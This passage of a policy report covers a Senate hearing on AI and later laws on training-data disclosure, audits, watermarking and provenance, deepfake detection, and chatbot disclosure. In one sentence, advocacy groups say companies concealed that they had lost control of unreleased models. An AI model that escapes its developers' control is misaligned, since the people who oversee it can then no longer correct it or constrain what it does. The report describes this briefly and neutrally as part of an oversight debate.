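Cantwell pressed the same point for local newspapers, using *The Seattle Times* as her example. When Gregory mentioned that other countries had looked for ways to fund journalism from social media, she replied that local journalism was already financing the websites and their models. She was "pretty sure" that about a quarter of big sites' online traffic involved revenue that belonged to news organisations, but gave no source for the figure. Krishnan wanted research on who sends readers to whom, since a chatbot might bring a newspaper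 extra visitors or might keep them by answering their questions itself.

The data record would help because a newspaper cannot easily ask for payment if it doesn't know that a company used its archive. Whether the company owes anything would still depend on copyright law and on "fair use", the rule that allows some copying without permission. Cantwell said Congress might have to revisit that rule. How a company obtained its copies can also matter a great deal. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

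### What became of outside testing

In late 2023, before Congress acted, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. The team deals mainly with security flaws, so it might investigate the invisible text in the CV, but it is a less natural place to report a tool that ranks women too low.

In July 2024 Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act. It would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators of AI systems. The bill resembles Krishnan's plan for NIST standards, except that Krishnan would have made the standards mandatory. It did not become law in that Congress.

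In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a stronger bill. It would require large developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy such models. Krishnan, by contrast, wanted outside tests wherever AI helped make an important decision, even if the model was small. A modest hiring tool whose vendor is not a large frontier developer could still do a lot of harm.

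In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for audits of AI models to be "both mandatory and conducted independently". They cited incidents involving AI agents that summer and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Voluntary disclosure is weakest in such cases, because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

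### What companies must disclose now

The European Union has gone further than Congress on documentation. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give useful information to companies that build on their models. They must also publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting copyright owners who opt out. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. These requirements are fairly close to Krishnan's data record, except that no independent auditor has to verify the summary.

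California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether it contains copyrighted material. Another state law, SB 53, was signed on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it requires large developers to publish key information about their models, including a framework for dealing with risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This requirement is a compulsory version of one part of Krishnan's incident team.

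Companies have asked for one federal transparency rule instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. One possibility is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which three House members introduced on 26 March 2026. "Foundation models" are large models that other products can build on. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) makes much the same complaint as Krishnan did in 2023, that the public generally cannot find out what data these models learned from or how companies trained and tested them.

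The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to write the disclosure requirements. A sponsor's statement carried by Capitol Releases lists training data sources, training methods and whether the model collects data from its users among the items to be disclosed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has endorsed the bill, which also seems to accommodate much of what Strayer wanted. According to ConductAtlas, companies could withhold details for security reasons if they briefly explained each omission, and the FTC would have to let them meet some or all of the requirements through a model card.

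A Senate bill followed in September. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported for Semafor that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford wanted the FTC to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) reported that the same four senators had written to eight companies in December 2025 to ask for information about the risks their chatbots posed to users. The text released by the Office of Sen. Katie Britt argued that public information on safety lets third-party evaluators assess a model's risks.

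In his answer to Luján, Krishnan recommended the Foundation Model Transparency Index as a way to track what companies disclose without waiting for a law. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score developers on 100 indicators, which cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the companies covered, so the fall does not necessarily mean any particular company became more secretive. Training data was still among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

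## Should AI-made content and chatbots be labelled?

Several senators wanted people to know when AI had made the pictures, videos and voices they encounter. The witnesses also discussed the simpler duty of telling people when they are talking to a chatbot.

### Three ways to mark a photograph

Gregory complained that people use "watermarking" as a catch-all for three different things. A visible label is a notice such as "Made with AI" on the picture itself. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that people cannot see but matching software can find. Signed provenance data is a record attached to the file, and C2PA publishes an open standard for it. The C2PA method has four steps:

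1. The camera or editing program writes down how it made or changed the file, including any use of AI.
2. It binds this record to the file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different code.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. Later, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If either check fails, someone has changed the file or the record since the signing.

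Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera, then uses an AI tool to add a stranded car. The tool puts a label in the corner, hides a watermark in the picture and adds the edit to the signed record. Someone else crops off the corner with an ordinary program and posts the picture on a social network that discards attached data.

| Method | After the AI edit | After the crop | After the upload |
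| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible label | Viewers see that someone used AI, but not where | Gone | Gone |
| Invisible watermark | The matching detector finds it | Often still detectable | Often still detectable, unless compression has damaged it |
| C2PA record | Viewers can check that a camera took the picture and an AI tool changed it | Missing, or fails the hash check | Missing |

If the photographer had posted the uncropped picture, the network could have read the record before discarding it and shown its own notice. A watermark can also help software find a stored copy of a lost record. Gregory therefore expected any effective system to combine signed records with visible labels, watermarks or both.

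### Who should have to mark what?

Krishnan asked Congress to require every model that produces content to mark its output, and to require a tool for detecting the mark. The rule would cover both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and modify. One of his reasons was that developers train new models on material from the internet and need to know how much of it came from older models, because that can affect how well the new ones work.

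He admitted that labelling text was an unsolved problem. A sentence has far fewer places to hide a mark than a photograph does, and copying the words into another document loses any attached record.

Open models are another difficulty, because a user who can change the code can switch off the watermark. Krishnan told Schatz in writing that some open-source models would never comply, but that it would be a major step if all the big developers adopted the requirements "voluntarily". He had, however, asked Congress to make them mandatory. Gregory suggested putting watermarks into the training data or the underlying model, where they might be harder to remove. He also warned that small developers may be unable to build reliable watermarks, so a badly designed rule could strengthen the largest companies.

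Gregory accepted that the law could require disclosure for some AI-made content. In his written answers, he said people have a right to know when content is substantially AI-based, particularly where a reasonable person would not expect it. But he opposed a blanket requirement for AI-made audio and video, and he pointed out that a dyslexic person might use AI just to make their writing clearer. He wanted provenance to always be opt-in for media made without AI.

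Gregory also wanted the record to leave out personal information unless the user chose to include it. He argued that viewers need to know how AI changed a picture, and can learn this without knowing who changed it. A survivor of domestic violence may have to stay anonymous, and an authoritarian government could use compulsory records to find someone who filmed its police. A provenance system could easily expose such personal information. Omaar's example of useful provenance data included the author's name and the location, the details Gregory most wanted to protect.

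Espinel told Schatz that nobody should remove a watermark from an authentic image. Gregory was more cautious about permanent marks because people sometimes need to redact sensitive material. The two positions are compatible if the permanent mark records only that a particular AI tool changed the image.

Gregory also warned that provenance records do not prove that content is true. A state-sponsored television channel could attach flawless records to misleading reports, while a citizen journalist might omit them for safety or lack the right camera. If viewers learn to treat the records as proof of honesty, they will believe the channel over the journalist.

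Strayer wanted NIST to help develop an open standard for provenance, and he wanted people to be taught what the marks mean. He did not call for a labelling mandate. Omaar also wanted NIST to support provenance, but as an alternative to laws requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI. She argued that such notices could defeat the purpose of products designed to sound human, such as tools for writing emails or serving customers. This is a fair point about an email that someone checks and sends under their own name, but it is much less persuasive about customer service, where customers may want to know they are dealing with AI even if the company benefits from sounding human.

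Huddleston objected that search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants all use AI, and that if the law required a notice on each of them, people would tire of the notices and learn nothing useful. This is a good argument against a law that covers every use of AI, but a weaker one against labels on realistic pictures and voices. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI editing should require a label, since many ordinary photographs now involve some.

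### Can people spot fakes without a label?

Gregory thought it unreasonable to expect people to spot AI-made content themselves. He discouraged advice such as looking for distorted hands, because developers soon fix these faults. He cited research including a 2023 study in which listeners recognised fake speech 73% of the time, and a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid in which people could not tell AI-made faces from real ones.

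Those results describe older technology. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid found that listeners correctly identified an AI voice only about 60% of the time. They also judged a cloned voice to belong to the same person as the original about 80% of the time. These findings suggest that the Pierce County parents in Cantwell's story could not have reliably told by listening whether the voice was real. The two speech studies used different recordings and tests, so the lower figure does not prove that people have got worse at detecting AI voices.

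A label would probably not have helped them either. A scammer has no reason to choose software that marks its output, and a frightened parent is unlikely to run a detector during a phone call. Krishnan told Klobuchar that audio watermarks could reduce such fraud if labelling and detection were required. The phone or the network would probably have to check for the watermark during the call.

Some detectors look for traces of AI in unmarked content. Gregory said these often need an expert to interpret their results, and may fail on a fake made with an unfamiliar method. Many also work less well in languages other than English. Cruz asked Krishnan how often the best tools wrongly identify real images as AI-made. Krishnan listed four research papers but gave no figure. The error rate matters a great deal if a platform puts warnings on people's photographs.

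Gregory said that journalists, human rights defenders and election officials most needed detection tools but often had none, and he told Cantwell that government-funded tools should reach them. In March 2023 WITNESS had begun piloting a Deepfake Rapid Response Force, which connects local journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. The force had taken cases in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Russian.

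Many of the cases WITNESS saw involved real recordings that someone had dismissed as fake. Researchers call the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In 2023, an Indian politician said that two embarrassing audio clips of him were AI fakes. The news site *Rest of World* had them tested with WITNESS's help, and the experts judged one authentic but reached no firm conclusion about the other. Gregory said that public use of unreliable detectors had sometimes increased doubts about real footage. Opt-in provenance could help, because a signed record from a camera gives a journalist some evidence besides her word.

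### Do labels survive on social networks?

Several large platforms have since promised to label AI-made content, but two tests in 2025 suggest that they often fail to. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put up 516 test posts containing AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

*The Washington Post* ran a smaller test that October, uploading one AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers could easily miss it. One video is too few to measure how often each platform fails, but the result fits Indicator's larger sample. Even if developers mark every file, the records don't inform the public if platforms discard or never display them. This supports Gregory's argument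 that responsibility must extend to the companies that distribute content.

### Election content

Klobuchar said she had introduced a bill "in the last hour" with Hawley, Susan Collins of Maine and Chris Coons of Delaware. It would ban deceptive AI-made content in political advertising, such as a fake video of a candidate. She argued that the most extreme fakes would confuse voters even with a label. She had a separate bill requiring disclaimers on other political advertisements with AI-made images or video.

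Gregory agreed that elections were a sensible place to start, provided the law protected satire. Krishnan wanted a code of conduct for AI-made media and suggested that the Federal Election Commission enforce it. The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved the ban in May 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress.

In February 2024, technology companies meeting in Munich voluntarily pledged to deal with election deepfakes. Schatz (2024), in *Schatz Statement On Tech Companies’ Pledge To Label Election-Related Deepfake Content*, welcomed the pledge but said that fraud and deception went far beyond elections. He wanted a law requiring labels on all AI-generated content, "no matter the context". Federal law limits what states can require on their own. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes,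 because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

### What Congress, California and the EU did

In July 2024, Cantwell introduced the bill she had promised, the COPIED Act, with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. It would direct NIST to develop standards for watermarks, provenance and detection, and would prohibit tampering with provenance data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the senators reintroduced it in 2025.

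In July 2023, two months before the hearing, Senator Brian Schatz introduced the AI Labeling Act with Kennedy. It covered text as well as images, audio and video. His office's *Schatz Calls For AI-Generated Content To Be Clearly Labeled To Combat Misinformation* presented the bill as a way to prevent misinformation and fraud. In the summer of 2026, Senator John Curtis's office's *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content* announced a new version from Schatz, Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* linked the new version to reports of scam calls that imitate a loved one's voice, a crime Cantwell had described three years earlier.

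The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* combines much of what the witnesses asked for. Developers would have to put a clear label on content the bill covers and embed a machine-readable record naming the AI system, its version, and the date and time. They would also have to make sure users and platforms could detect the content. The record would not have to identify the user, which partly meets Gregory's demand for privacy, but the bill does not forbid companies from including the user's name.

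Platforms would have to display a notice on any covered content that carries such a record, and could not remove the record, even when a user shares the content to another site. They would also have to try in good faith to counter the liar's dividend. The FTC would enforce these duties and could exempt trivial content, which might reduce the notice fatigue Huddleston feared. NIST would set up a working group to help specify standards. The bill would penalise people who knowingly add false provenance information to deceive others, but it would let researchers tamper with marks in good faith to test them.

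The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The law does not rely on labels, which do little to help a woman whose face someone has put on a sexual image. Platforms had a year to set up a process for removing intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Gregory had told Cantwell that sexual deepfakes were a suitable subject for legislation, and the subcommittee heard from Dorota Mani, the mother of a victim, at a hearing in November 2024. Cruz, who had urged Congress to pause before regulating AI, sponsored the law with Klobuchar.

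California has gone further on labels. Its AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Developers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, which Krishnan had called an unsolved problem. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data they find and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer to record this data, though owners can decline, as Gregory wanted.

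Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. Developers must mark AI-generated content, including text, so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, with lighter duties for satire and art. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of systems already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable marks.

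### Should a chatbot have to say what it is?

Notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot caused much less disagreement. The company running the chatbot controls the conversation, so it can show a notice without worrying that someone will crop it out. Espinel suggested giving the notice in the reply to a customer's first question. Krishnan also wanted disclosure, but thought the best form depended on the context.

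Gregory asked for a visible or audible notice at the start of a conversation, lasting signals during it, and regular reminders when a chatbot adopts a human-like persona. ITI's Strayer took a narrower position, telling Hickenlooper that consumers should get clear notices when a generative system could "materially deceive or influence" their decisions. That standard leaves companies some room to decide that a particular chatbot doesn't need a notice.

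The EU's Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Schatz's 2026 bill would require anyone offering users a chatbot to provide a clear notice. Several states already have rules. Utah's 2024 law requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks. Since November 2025, New York has required notices from "companion" chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship.

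California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Companies must give a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is AI. But a lonely teenager may know that a companion is a program and still depend on it. The New York and California laws therefore also require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide.
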